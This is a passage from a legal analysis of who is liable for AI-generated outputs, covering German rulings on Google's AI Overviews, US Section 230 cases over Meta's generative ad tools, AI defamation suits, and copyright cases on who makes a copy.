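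Two claims failed. The first was that the publishers worked with a particular debt collection company. The publishers had offered no evidence that this was false, and the court didn't consider it damaging enough to shift the burden of proof. The second, that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means, appeared in neither overview. At most, readers might draw that conclusion themselves, and the court refused to prohibit Google from causing readers to form an opinion.

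### Whether Google had to know

Calling Google a direct interferer suggests that it was liable from the moment the first overview appeared. But in paragraph 45 of the judgment, the judges write that a duty to check the content might arise only after a notice. They didn't have to decide this, because it was undisputed that the publishers had notified Google by email and through its form.

The open point affects when the publishers could have asked for an injunction. As far as the judgment shows, nobody at Google knew about the overview on 20 January. If no notice is necessary, the publishers could have gone to court the next day; otherwise they had to wait until Google had received the complaint of 2 February and failed to deal with it.

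LG München I decided that the duty to check is not limited to obvious violations. Google could have compared the overview with its sources and had not done so even after the complaints. Grünecker suspects that this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the attribution of the text, because it affects how they handle every complaint.

Such a comparison shows only whether the sources support a text, which may still be false. In the merged-companies variant of the supplier check, it would reveal the mistake at once, because the page about the insolvency concerns another firm. In the false-page variant, the assistant's answer matches the trade-news article, so a vendor that compared them would find nothing wrong. The vendor might then avoid liability if a notice triggers the duty and the comparison fulfils it, but if the vendor is a direct interferer without further conditions,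 it is liable for the false statement anyway.

The court also held that Google could not use the DSA's hosting safe harbour, because it had done more than host. This holding would matter more in a suit for damages than it did for the injunction, since the safe harbours don't rule out court orders to end a violation.

The judges granted the injunction even though Google had stopped showing the disputed overviews by the time of the ruling. Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims, and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. A website owner can remove a false claim by deleting the page, but Google writes a new overview for every search, so a claim that is gone from one overview may appear in the next.

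### Scent twins in Berlin

The claimant in Berlin belonged to a perfume and cosmetics group and was entitled to enforce several EU trademarks. It complained about "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate the smell of a well-known brand. When users asked Google to name scent twins of a particular perfume, Google listed companies that sold them and linked to their websites. It did this both in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, a separate function in which users put questions directly to the AI. Above some of the overviews, Google also displayed advertisements for the original perfumes and for imitations.

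The distributor used many of the arguments that had worked in Munich. It said that Google had developed and trained the AI, decided which pages to index, formatted the answers, placed them above the ordinary results and profited from the advertisements. It concluded that the answers were new content of Google's own, or at least content that Google had adopted.

A trademark owner can only stop someone who uses the mark, and EU law defines "use" narrowly. LG Berlin II (2026) took two requirements from the case law of the Court of Justice of the EU, including *Google France*. A company must actively use the sign, with direct or indirect control over that use, and it must do so in its own commercial communication, meaning communication that promotes its own goods, services or activities. Providing the technical conditions for others to use a sign isn't enough, even if the company earns money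 from doing so.

The judges found that Google met neither requirement. An average user doesn't assume that a search engine has a business connection with every perfume in its results. The advertisements didn't change this, because under *Google France* a search company can take money for advertisements without itself using the trademarks in them.

That would have been enough to dismiss the trademark claim, but the court also described what an overview is. It held that a reasonably attentive user recognises an overview as a new format for search results, in which the AI summarises what it has found. The user sees the many links, excerpts and preview images and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. Google therefore had not adopted the content and did not need to distance itself from it. The judges said this would be true even if the AI did not expressly refer to its sources.

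They also found that Google did not steer the content. In their view, the answer depended only on which third-party information fitted the user's question, according to patterns the AI had recognised. The distributor had presented nothing to suggest that Google preferred its advertising customers' websites.

This is unconvincing as an account of how the technology works. Google chooses how its search ranks pages, which determines which pages the model receives, and it also chooses how to train and instruct the model. LG Berlin II mentions in its description of the facts that the AI follows instructions for summarising the pages. The finding makes more sense as a statement about the particular answer, since nobody at Google decided that a certain imitation should appear next to a certain perfume.

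The Berlin court also had to distinguish a 2018 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice on a shopping website's internal search function. The Federal Court held that the website's operator used trademarks itself, partly because its software selected results by analysing customers' behaviour. The Berlin court saw no comparable influence in Google's case. But both companies let software choose the results, so the clearer difference is that the shopping website's operator used the marks as keywords in its own commercial communication.

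The unfair competition claim failed because Google and the perfume distributor are not competitors. Google runs a search engine and receives no payment for the links inside its answers. The court considered any help the answers gave sellers of imitations a side effect.

### Where the rulings collide

Commentators disagree on whether the two judgments are compatible. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents them as opposites. In *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the law firm SKW Schwarz thinks the judgments need not contradict each other, because one overview went well beyond its sources and the other largely stayed within them.

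| | LG München I | LG Berlin II |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claim | Damage to a company's reputation | Trademark use and unfair competition |
| Objection to the text | It made false accusations, some of them found in no linked source | It named brands next to imitations, whatever the source |
| What an average user sees | A self-contained answer with no reason to check it | A summary of other people's pages |
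| Google's control | Only Google can influence the algorithms | Google does not steer the result |
| Notice | The publishers gave notice, and the court left open whether they had to | The distributor did not base its claim on Google's inaction after notice |

The outcomes are easy to reconcile. Even if the Berlin judges had agreed that the answer was Google's own text, the trademark claim could still have failed. A newspaper that recommends cheap alternatives to a famous perfume also writes its own text, but a trademark claim against it could fail because it isn't selling perfume. The publishers in Munich did not have to show anything about commercial communication.

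The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Berlin court went beyond trademark law and asked whether Google had adopted the content and visibly taken responsibility for it, the same test that LG München I took from the Federal Court of Justice. The two courts applied this test to the same product, with the same kinds of links, but reached opposite views of what an average user understands.

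SKW Schwarz's distinction explains part of this. The Berlin court assumed that an overview reproduces what third parties have published. In the Munich case, no third party had published the most serious accusation, so Google had no third-party statement to adopt. The Berlin reasoning does not obviously cover such a case.

But the Berlin court did not closely examine whether the overview was faithful to its sources. According to SKW Schwarz, the court found that a link backed every statement in the overview, though the judgment mentions only numerous links. The court also said that the result would be the same without express references to sources, which makes it hard to read the decision as a reward for careful sourcing.

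The two rulings therefore conflict about overviews that follow their sources. If a website falsely reports that the haulier is insolvent and the overview repeats this in new words, the Berlin reasoning suggests that the statement remains the website's, while the Munich court's treatment of the customer reviews suggests that it is also Google's. Munich's view is more persuasive for a reputation claim, because the reader gets the accusation from Google, in Google's wording, and may never see the original site. The Berlin case involved no false accusation, only a distributor's objection to its brands being mentioned at all.

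Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach because it stays closer to the traditional distinction between content providers and intermediaries. The firm fears that treating every generated answer as the provider's statement would encourage companies to suppress too much. It also relies on an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat every output as authored by the AI provider. The code is weak support because it deals with transparency and risk management, and a company with such duties can still be liable for what it publishes.

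Other German courts have leaned towards Munich. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists three, each of which used a different route:

- Frankfurt Regional Court accepted in September 2025 that a company could in principle be liable under competition law for a false overview. As PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports, it dismissed the case, a surgeon's suit against Google, because the overview turned out not to be false.
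- Hamburg Regional Court applied personality rights to something a chatbot had made up, also in September 2025.
- Hamm Higher Regional Court based a similar responsibility on unfair competition law in May 2026.

Vetrugno calls this a convergence but leaves out the Berlin ruling, which fits the pattern least. The Frankfurt court's remarks were also not the basis for its decision.

### Unsupported claims and unopened links

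Both courts made assumptions about users without citing any research on how people read overviews. Press coverage of the rulings gives few numbers on the subject, but *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says* cites a July 2025 Pew survey finding that most people do not click on the source links in an overview.

This supports the Munich court's view that the opportunity to check the sources does little to protect the person an overview accuses. It doesn't refute the Berlin court, because users may understand that they are reading a summary of other people's pages and still not open them. Someone who reads that a publisher is a fraud will probably avoid its shop, whether or not they realize they are reading a summary.

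PPC Land reports that across 300,000 search terms, clicks on the top-ranking ordinary results were 34.5% lower when an overview appeared. It doesn't explain the method, and some of the gap may come from the kinds of question that trigger an overview, since people who want a quick fact may click less anyway. The figure also leaves out clicks on the sources inside the overview, which are the relevant clicks for Google's argument that users can check the overview.

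*German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) cites a study which found that overviews regularly contain incorrect information and facts that their cited sources do not support. These faults have different legal consequences. German law generally requires people to put up with true statements of fact, so an unsupported statement gives the person it describes no claim if it is true, but a false statement can be unlawful even if its source supports it. A high rate of unsupported statements would therefore not mean an equally high rate of liability, but it would show how often the comparison that the Munich court expected of Google would reveal a problem.

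### Google's reply and the appeals

Google said on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal against the Munich judgment. It said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). A spokesperson also said that Google invests heavily in the quality of overviews so that the vast majority of answers are accurate (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). A low error rate would not have helped Google in Munich, because the claim depended on particular statements about two companies and required no proof of fault.

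The Munich ruling was not final when Google announced its appeal. Both it and the Berlin ruling came from interim proceedings, so the Munich publishers could use a sworn statement to establish that they had no connection with the dubious companies. The judges in the Hamm case allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may then reach the underlying question. That case concerns unfair competition law, so a ruling might settle when a company is responsible for its AI's statements but not whether a victim of defamation must complain first.

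## Generated wording: Meta's advertising tools and Section 230

If the two German publishers had sued in the United States, Google could have asked the court to dismiss the case under Section 230, which protects a company from liability only for information that "another" content provider supplied. A company whose software reworded someone else's material has to argue that the rewording did not make it a content provider too. Courts judge this by the material contribution test, which a federal appeals court set out in a 2008 case about a flat-sharing website.

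### A required question and a blank text box

Roommate.com matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. New users had to answer questions before they could search its roughly 150,000 listings. They had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and then say what they would accept in a flatmate. They picked the answers from menus the company had written. They could also describe themselves in an empty text box called "Additional Comments", where some asked for white flatmates only.

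Two fair housing groups sued the company for breaking discrimination laws. In the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com* (2008), the judges went through the site feature by feature:

| Feature | What the company did | Immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration questions | Wrote them and made answers compulsory | No |
| Profile pages | Displayed the compulsory answers | No |
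| Search and email alerts | Used those answers to hide listings from some users | No |
| "Additional Comments" | Offered an empty box and published the text unchanged | Yes |

Under the statute, a company is a content provider if it is responsible even "in part" for the "development" of information. The majority chose a middle definition of development, under which a company is a developer only if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". In the broadest sense, a search engine develops everything it lists, so nobody would have immunity. If the word covered only content that originates entirely with the website, "in part" would mean nothing.

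In the Ninth Circuit's examples, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's libellous message or shortens it keeps the immunity, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the deletion creates the libel. An ordinary search engine is a "neutral tool", so the search company does not contribute to anything unlawful when somebody searches for "white roommate". The court also said that close cases should be resolved in favour of immunity, since Section 230 is meant to spare websites long and expensive lawsuits as well as liability.

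Three of the eleven judges dissented in part. They thought sorting and searching users' information was exactly what Congress had wanted to protect, and that the majority had confused whether the site was immune with whether it had broken the law. The two questions are hard to separate under this test, because a court can't say who contributed to the illegality until it knows what the illegality is. A dating site that makes its users state their race might therefore be immune from a libel claim but not from a discrimination claim over the same profile.

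### Eighty-six versions of a scam

*Bouck v. Meta Platforms* began with a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters promote a cheap share and sell their own holdings to the people they have persuaded. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram offered free stock tips from well-known financial figures. Clicking led people to WhatsApp groups, where the scammers pressed them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The shares became nearly worthless, and the buyers sued Meta, which owns all three services.

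According to the extracts from the court's opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), the plaintiffs said that the scammers had used three of Meta's tools for advertisers:

- **Flexible Format** selects the images, the layout and the place where each user sees an advertisement.
- **Dynamic Creative** mixes an advertiser's pictures, text and buttons into new combinations.
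- **Advantage+ Creative** uses generative AI to write variations of the text, alter images and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

The scammers allegedly used these tools to spread at least 86 variations of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. The complaint also drew on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who requested an advertisement from Advantage+ Creative asking people if they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced versions with that phrase, but also sentences the journalist had not written, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system".

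On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court for Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The advertisements were unlawful because of the false statements in them, and the plaintiffs had alleged that Meta helped build them by "literally generating" text and images. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the offending content came only from the scammers. Seeborg accepted that the tools would not have produced such language without the scammers' input, but held that it was "still the creation of Meta".

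At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Meta's software wrote any sentence in the advertisements these investors saw. The Reuters experiment is evidence of what the tool can do, but it does not show what the tool did for these scammers.

For the claim of aiding and abetting fraud, the plaintiffs also had to show that Meta knew about the fraud. Seeborg thought a jury could infer this because the advertisements had passed Meta's review and were "facially ridiculous". One offered daily returns several times the average annual return on US shares. Meta answered that its review relied heavily on software. The judge called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software for the job.

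The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that Meta had no specific knowledge of these advertisements, and that the judge's reasoning penalises a company for automated review when it could have had no review at all. In *Prodigy*, too, screening posts had left a company worse off. The objection is weaker against the judge's other suggestion, that Meta might have acquired knowledge when a scammer asked the generative tool for a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits, because Meta's software was then helping to write the advertisement, not just screening it. But neither theory explains when information inside a computer system counts as the company's knowledge.

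The law firm Finnegan expected Meta's knowledge to be a central issue once the parties began exchanging evidence. Before the case reached that stage, Seeborg dismissed it on 11 June under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars certain state-law suits over false statements connected with the purchase of securities. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself had helped to make false statements, but that argument brought their claims within the securities act. They argued that Meta's statements had not been material to their decision to buy the shares. Seeborg answered that the act barred the suit if the statements were material, and that the claims failed anyway if they weren't.

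The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls this a "switcheroo" because plaintiffs get around Section 230 with an argument that then defeats the rest of their case. In July the same court dismissed two similar suits against Meta, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for the same reason. This problem is specific to securities claims, however. If the haulier in the supplier check proved that the assistant's false sentence was the vendor's own, that would defeat the vendor's immunity and help establish the defamation claim.

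### Amplification, layout and "shaping"

On the same day, Seeborg reached the opposite result in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. It also concerned scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks, but these plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements by showing them to more people or to more likely victims. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim. In the passages Goldman quotes, Seeborg reasons that the scammers alone chose to fake the endorsements, and that Meta's distribution tools were neutral as to content, even if they may have helped the fraud succeed.

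The two rulings are consistent if the law distinguishes what an advertisement says from who sees it. Not all courts elsewhere accept that distinction. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit denied immunity for a recommendation algorithm that had shown a child a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge". A suit like *Suddeth* might therefore survive in Pennsylvania, which is in that circuit, and fail in California.

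Layout and selection fall between wording and distribution. Dynamic Creative can make a new advertisement without writing any new words. *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), which preceded *Bouck* in the same district court, came close to treating such tools as a contribution to the advertisements. Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, had complained to Facebook for years about advertisements that used his name and face to promote fraudulent investments. His complaint alleged that Meta "ultimately determines" what the finished advertisements look like and that its AI tools automatically optimise them for engagement. The court held that this raised a factual dispute about Meta's role, so the case could continue. Seeborg later read the decision as accepting that optimising an advertisement's appearance was enough to defeat immunity.

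Goldman called the *Forrest* opinion "surprising and troubling" in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*. If any shaping of an advertisement can defeat immunity, a platform could lose it for cropping a photograph or enlarging a headline, even if the lie was already complete. Under the 2008 test, such changes should affect immunity only if they contribute to what makes the advertisement unlawful. Letting doubtful cases proceed as factual disputes is also hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's instruction to resolve close cases in favour of immunity.

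Courts often try to mark the limit of Section 230 protection by calling a tool "neutral". In *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*, Goldman calls "neutral tools" an oxymoron and rejects the idea that Section 230 protects only conduits. The statute supports the second point, since its definition of a protected service includes software that picks, chooses and analyses content. A company can actively select and arrange information and still be publishing somebody else's. The narrow ground for *Bouck*, that Meta's tool allegedly wrote some of the false statements, is therefore better than the broader one it took from *Forrest*.

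The case for protecting generative AI builds on the same tradition. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) compares a platform to the owner of a pipe, who isn't responsible for the water in it. Appeals courts have protected Facebook's suggestions of Hamas content and another network's group recommendations because the algorithms passed on what users had written regardless of its substance. The same reasoning could extend to a generative tool that analyses and organises users' posts. The law firm also cites *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which the court ruled that a platform doesn't lose its immunity by using AI for moderation.

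The argument is strongest for systems that sort or label existing text and weakens when they generate new text. Crowell & Moring accept this, warning that a summary of user reviews may be new content and advising platforms to keep hosting separate from generating. They also recommend keeping records to prove that an output derives from what users said. Such records may not be enough after *Bouck*, because Seeborg agreed that the scammers had inspired the advertisements but still treated the added language as Meta's.

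### Quotation, paraphrase and retrieval

Three years before *Bouck*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argued in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that immunity would depend on how a system produces its text. An extractive system answers only with passages copied from existing sources, while an abstractive system paraphrases its sources or composes something new. Henderson et al. expected extractive answers to be immune in most cases, because courts had already protected similar search results. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held Google immune for the automatically produced snippets under its links. Henderson et al. expected a model that composes text from its training to get little protection.

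Copying the exact words does not guarantee immunity, though. Asked what to do when somebody has a seizure, Google once showed a passage from a medical website listing what *not* to do. Every word came from the website, but the presentation reversed the meaning, and Henderson and colleagues thought a court might refuse immunity for this reason. The output filter in the supplier check raises a similar problem. It added nothing, but it left a false impression by removing the sentence about the registration number, much like the editor who deletes "not". A court might still distinguish the two, because the editor in the Ninth Circuit's example deleted the word to create a libel, while the filter was only applying a general rule.

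Retrieval falls between extraction and free composition, because the model is given sources but can depart from them. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of early AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences. They predicted that it would be complicated to determine how much of an answer came from third parties and how much from the model.

*Bouck* supports their view that a company can lose its immunity by generating new wording, but it doesn't settle the harder part of the retrieval problem. Goldman suggests that one possible reading of the decision is that Section 230 covers a model's output only where it repeats existing material verbatim. On that reading, a vendor would lose its immunity if its assistant accurately paraphrased the trade-news site's false report about the haulier, because the sentence was new. The material contribution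 test supports the opposite result, because the report was already false and rewording it is closer to correcting its spelling than to deleting "not". The decision doesn't require the reading Goldman suggests, since Seeborg stressed that Meta had generated some of the false statements themselves. In the merged-companies variant, where the model invented the connection with the insolvent firm, the vendor would have trouble claiming immunity under either approach.

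The search company in the supplier check has a simpler defence, because it only returned other people's pages. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a federal court in California repeated in August 2025, in *Stearns v. Google*, that Section 230 generally protects search engines. Some assistants also search their users' inboxes and files, which may be riskier than retrieving public web pages. The Ninth Circuit said in 2008 that an editor who publishes an email its author never offered for publication is responsible for the decision to publish.

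Who trained the model also matters. Henderson and colleagues note that many developers pay people to write model answers and correct outputs, which makes a developer look more like a company that produces its own content. They think a company that merely hosts another firm's model is probably immune, even where the firm that created the model is not. The software vendor could therefore argue that the false sentence came from "another" content provider, the model developer. The Munich court's emphasis on who offers the AI to users suggests the opposite result. The vendor also wrote the instructions and its orchestrator chose the passages, so a US court might find it responsible "in part". Meta supplied both the generative tool and the platform, so *Bouck* gives no guidance on how to divide responsibility between two companies.

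### Defamation suits over AI answers

People defamed by AI systems seem to be in a better position than the investors in *Bouck*, because they can often point to a sentence that no human wrote. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over about two years.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor with 200 employees, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had searched for the company on Google and read that the Minnesota attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales practices. No government had sued Wolf River. Mealey's' *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reports that the attorney general had taken action against several other solar companies. Google's model may have confused Wolf River with one of them, as the assistant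 confused the haulier with an insolvent firm. According to the complaint, quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, none of the sources Google cited contained the accusation.

Wolf River and four of its officers sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved the case to federal court that summer. In July, Wolf River asked to have it sent back. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes that request as still pending, so the parties were arguing over which court should hear the case, a question that comes before any ruling on immunity.

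Robby Starbuck's suit has gone further. Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025 in which Google's AI products attributed sexual assaults, a shooting and other crimes to him, sometimes with invented sources. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July. Google had argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people, or actual malice. US law requires public figures to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Google did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

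Part of Starbuck's evidence is output from Google's chatbot stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered a bias against people like him. Google pointed out that Starbuck was relying on a system that he himself said kept getting the facts wrong. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge nevertheless thought it too early to rule out that the system could "review and understand its own programming". A chatbot's account of its own statistics is weak evidence, and the ruling doesn't make it stronger, because Delaware lets a case proceed if success is merely possible. Starbuck had also described two people who approached him after reading the accusations.

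James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, sued Google because its AI Overviews said that he was serving a life sentence, and later that he had murdered three women. One overview cited Wikipedia, but according to Keene the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Google defended the overviews as starting points for research, not statements of fact, and cited a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed, partly because the parties disagreed about whether the disclaimer had appeared. Keene amended his suit on 14 October to add more overviews, the latest from 28 September. He also has to prove actual malice, and argues that Google kept publishing false claims long after he first complained to it in May 2025. Such a complaint makes no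 difference to a company's immunity under Section 230, but it can be important evidence of actual malice if the suit gets past the immunity defence.

Bot Mutiny mentions no Section 230 argument in Keene's case either. In a Hoover Institution discussion of Starbuck's suit, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer explain why they think the statute does not protect AI-generated content. Google did not concede this point by arguing others first, and it may have had tactical reasons for that order. But if Wolf River and Keene are right that the cited sources never contained the accusations, Google would struggle to name another "information content provider" that supplied them.

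## Copying on request: copyright rulings on who makes the copy

Wolf River and Keene say Google's AI made up the accusations against them. In a copyright case, the words or pictures clearly come from somebody else, and the parties argue about who copied them. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright claims, but an AI company can argue that the user made the copy by asking for it.

In the United States, direct infringement, which means making the copy oneself, carries strict liability, so a company that directly infringes is liable even if it did not know whose text it was copying. If the user made the copy, the copyright owner must also prove that the company is responsible for the user's infringement, for example by showing what the company knew or intended.

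### Photocopiers, recorders and tiny antennas

Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister who had become a critic, posted texts by the movement's founder to an online discussion group. Netcom, an internet access company, supplied the connection, and its computers automatically stored each post for eleven days. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal district court in California compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it, and held that it was not a direct infringer. Direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", a phrase quoted in National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026). Volition here doesn't mean a wish to infringe. It means conduct close enough to the copying to make somebody the maker of the copy. Netcom still faced a claim that it had contributed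 to Erlich's infringement by leaving the posts up after a complaint. (Congress wrote section 512 three years later.)

Cablevision, a cable television company, tested the idea with a video recorder that stood on its own premises. A customer at home chose a programme and pressed record, and Cablevision's computers stored a separate copy for that customer. Television companies sued for direct infringement only. In *Cartoon Network v. Cablevision* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit looked at two kinds of copy:

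- **Buffer copies.** Cablevision's system ran every channel through a buffer, whether or not anyone was recording. The buffer never held more than 1.2 seconds of a programme, and the judges considered this too brief to count as a copy.
- **Playback copies.** These lasted, but the customer made them. The judges attributed volition to "the person who actually presses the button", not to the owner of the machine.

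The judges contrasted asking a shop employee to copy something with commanding a machine that responds automatically. They conceded that Cablevision was more involved than a copy shop, since it chose which channels to carry. But it had no control over what those channels broadcast. It had much more control over its video-on-demand service, where it picked the individual programmes.

Aereo, a start-up, built its service around this ruling. It filled a warehouse with thousands of coin-sized antennas. When a subscriber chose a broadcast, Aereo assigned one antenna to that person, saved a separate copy and streamed it only to them. The company argued that it only rented out equipment. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. Congress had changed the law in 1976 to cover cable systems that pick up broadcasts, and the majority thought Aereo was doing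 essentially the same thing, despite differences in equipment that neither subscribers nor broadcasters would notice.

The Aereo decision makes it risky to rely on engineering alone to avoid liability, but it is narrow. It concerned the right to perform a work in public, not the right to copy it, and the majority said that a user's part in choosing content might matter for other technologies. Lower courts continued to require volition in later copying cases. Justice Scalia's dissent may be more useful for AI. He would have ruled for Aereo because its subscribers chose the programmes, and he compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. But he treated a service like Netflix as a direct performer because it chooses the content on offer, even though it also responds automatically.

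### Whether a prompt is a button

A prompt starts an automatic process, much as the record button did for Cablevision's customers. But those customers received exactly the programme they picked, whereas someone who asks an AI system about a company usually has no particular article in mind.

National Law Review gives arguments for and against treating the user as the one who makes the copy. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an AI system to giving a hired artist general instructions. On that basis the Office doubts that prompting alone makes anyone an author, and it may follow that prompting doesn't make anyone a copier either. But a user who designs a prompt specifically to extract a protected work may well supply the volition. As of March 2026, US courts had not directly decided whether users are liable for infringing outputs.

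The comparison with authorship is weak because someone who photocopies a novel makes a copy without being an author. The artist's discretion is the more useful part of the comparison. Cablevision's machine had no discretion, so the court could treat the customer's command as the whole cause. An AI system is also a machine, but it makes some of the choices that the Second Circuit associated with a human employee.

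### GEMA v. OpenAI: nine song lyrics

Munich Regional Court I dealt with the question six months before its ruling on AI Overviews. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" and received long passages of the originals, sometimes mixed with invented lines. They had switched off online search, so the words came from the trained model, not a web page.

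OpenAI replied that the user alone makes such a copy, because the prompt starts the process and determines the output's content. It also accused the lawyers of provoking the outputs. They had tried the prompts several times and set up customised versions of the chatbot as "experts on song lyrics".

In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (judgment of 11 November 2025, GRUR-RS 2025, 30204), LG München I held OpenAI responsible for the copies of lyrics that its models produced in response to prompts. Under German case law, the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings it about, and the court asked who had control over that act. OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and designed the models' architecture. The prompts were simple and contained none of the lyrics, and the court held that merely triggering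 a copy did not make the user its maker.

Like the court in *Cablevision*, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the users of internet radio recorders as the makers of their recordings. LG München I distinguished OpenAI's models from those services because the services supply only the equipment, while the models already contained the songs. The court rejected OpenAI's comparison with hosting platforms for the same reason, since those platforms store what other people upload.

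The judges accepted that control could pass to a user who provokes an output, but didn't say what would count as provocation. Telling a chatbot that it is an expert on lyrics evidently didn't count. A user who supplied half a verse and rejected every answer until the rest was right would be a harder case. GEMA won an injunction, information about OpenAI's revenue from the infringements, and a declaration that OpenAI owes damages. It lost its claim that false attribution of the altered lyrics violated the writers' personality rights. The case has gone on appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court.

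### Getty v. Stability: watermarks nobody asked for

The English High Court reached a similar view of the user's role a week earlier, in a trademark dispute. Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures from the web, including photographs from the agency Getty Images. Some of the generated pictures had distorted versions of the watermarks "Getty Images" or "iStock", a Getty brand. Getty had also claimed that the outputs infringed its copyright, but dropped that claim during the trial after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

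In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's argument that the user was responsible for whatever appeared in a picture. Stability had trained the model and could have kept watermarked photographs out of the training data, which a user could not do. This reasoning is persuasive because hardly anyone wants a watermark across a picture, so the user's prompt doesn't explain why one appears.

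Getty won very little, however. The judge found infringement only for some watermarks from early versions of the model. For the oldest versions, she found it only where people had used Stability's own online services. For two later versions, she had no evidence that any user in the United Kingdom had received a watermark. A company may therefore be responsible in principle for its model's outputs and still win most of the case because the claimant cannot show that ordinary users receive the disputed ones.

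The judgment fits poorly with the Berlin ruling on scent twins, where the judges thought Google neither steered its answers nor used the perfume brands in its own commercial communication. But the facts differed, because Google's answers named the brands to tell users about other companies' perfumes, while Stability's software put Getty's mark on a picture it had made.

### Three copies of one web page

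The Munich and London judges both relied on control over training. A system that uses retrieval may repeat an article that wasn't in its model's training data, so the same reasoning doesn't automatically apply. Retrieval can also produce several copies of the article at different times.

| Copy | How it arises | Case for treating the user as its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Index copy | A crawler downloads the page and stores its text for later searches | None, because the user hasn't asked anything yet |
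| Input copy | The orchestrator places the text in the model's input | Weak, unless the user named the page |
| Displayed copy | The answer repeats the page's wording | Stronger if the user asked for that text, but the model still chose the words |

Companies have other defences for the index copy, such as fair use in the United States, but they can't attribute it to a user's prompt because the copy is made before any prompt is written. *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019) supports this reasoning. Polyvore users saved pictures from other sites, and Polyvore's software then made extra copies that no user had requested. The Second Circuit sent the case back because Polyvore itself might count as the maker of those extra copies.

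If a page's text disappears from the model's input as soon as the model has answered, the company can argue that the text, like the buffered data in *Cablevision*, was too short-lived to count as a copy. But a system may need the text for longer than the 1.2 seconds that data stayed in that buffer, and the argument fails if the company keeps the input in a log.

EU law may be stricter about automatic storage. According to IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law, Advocate General Emiliou argued in *Austro-Mechana* (C-579/24) that when platforms store their users' uploads, the platforms themselves make the copies. An advocate general advises the Court of Justice before it rules. On that view, Netcom itself would have copied the works, even though Erlich chose what to post.

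Fourteen publishers, including Forbes, The Atlantic and the Guardian, sued the Canadian model developer Cohere in New York in February 2025. They alleged unlawful copying in training, during retrieval and in answers that repeated articles or summarised them closely enough to replace them. They also brought trademark claims, alleging that Cohere's system had put their names on articles they never published.

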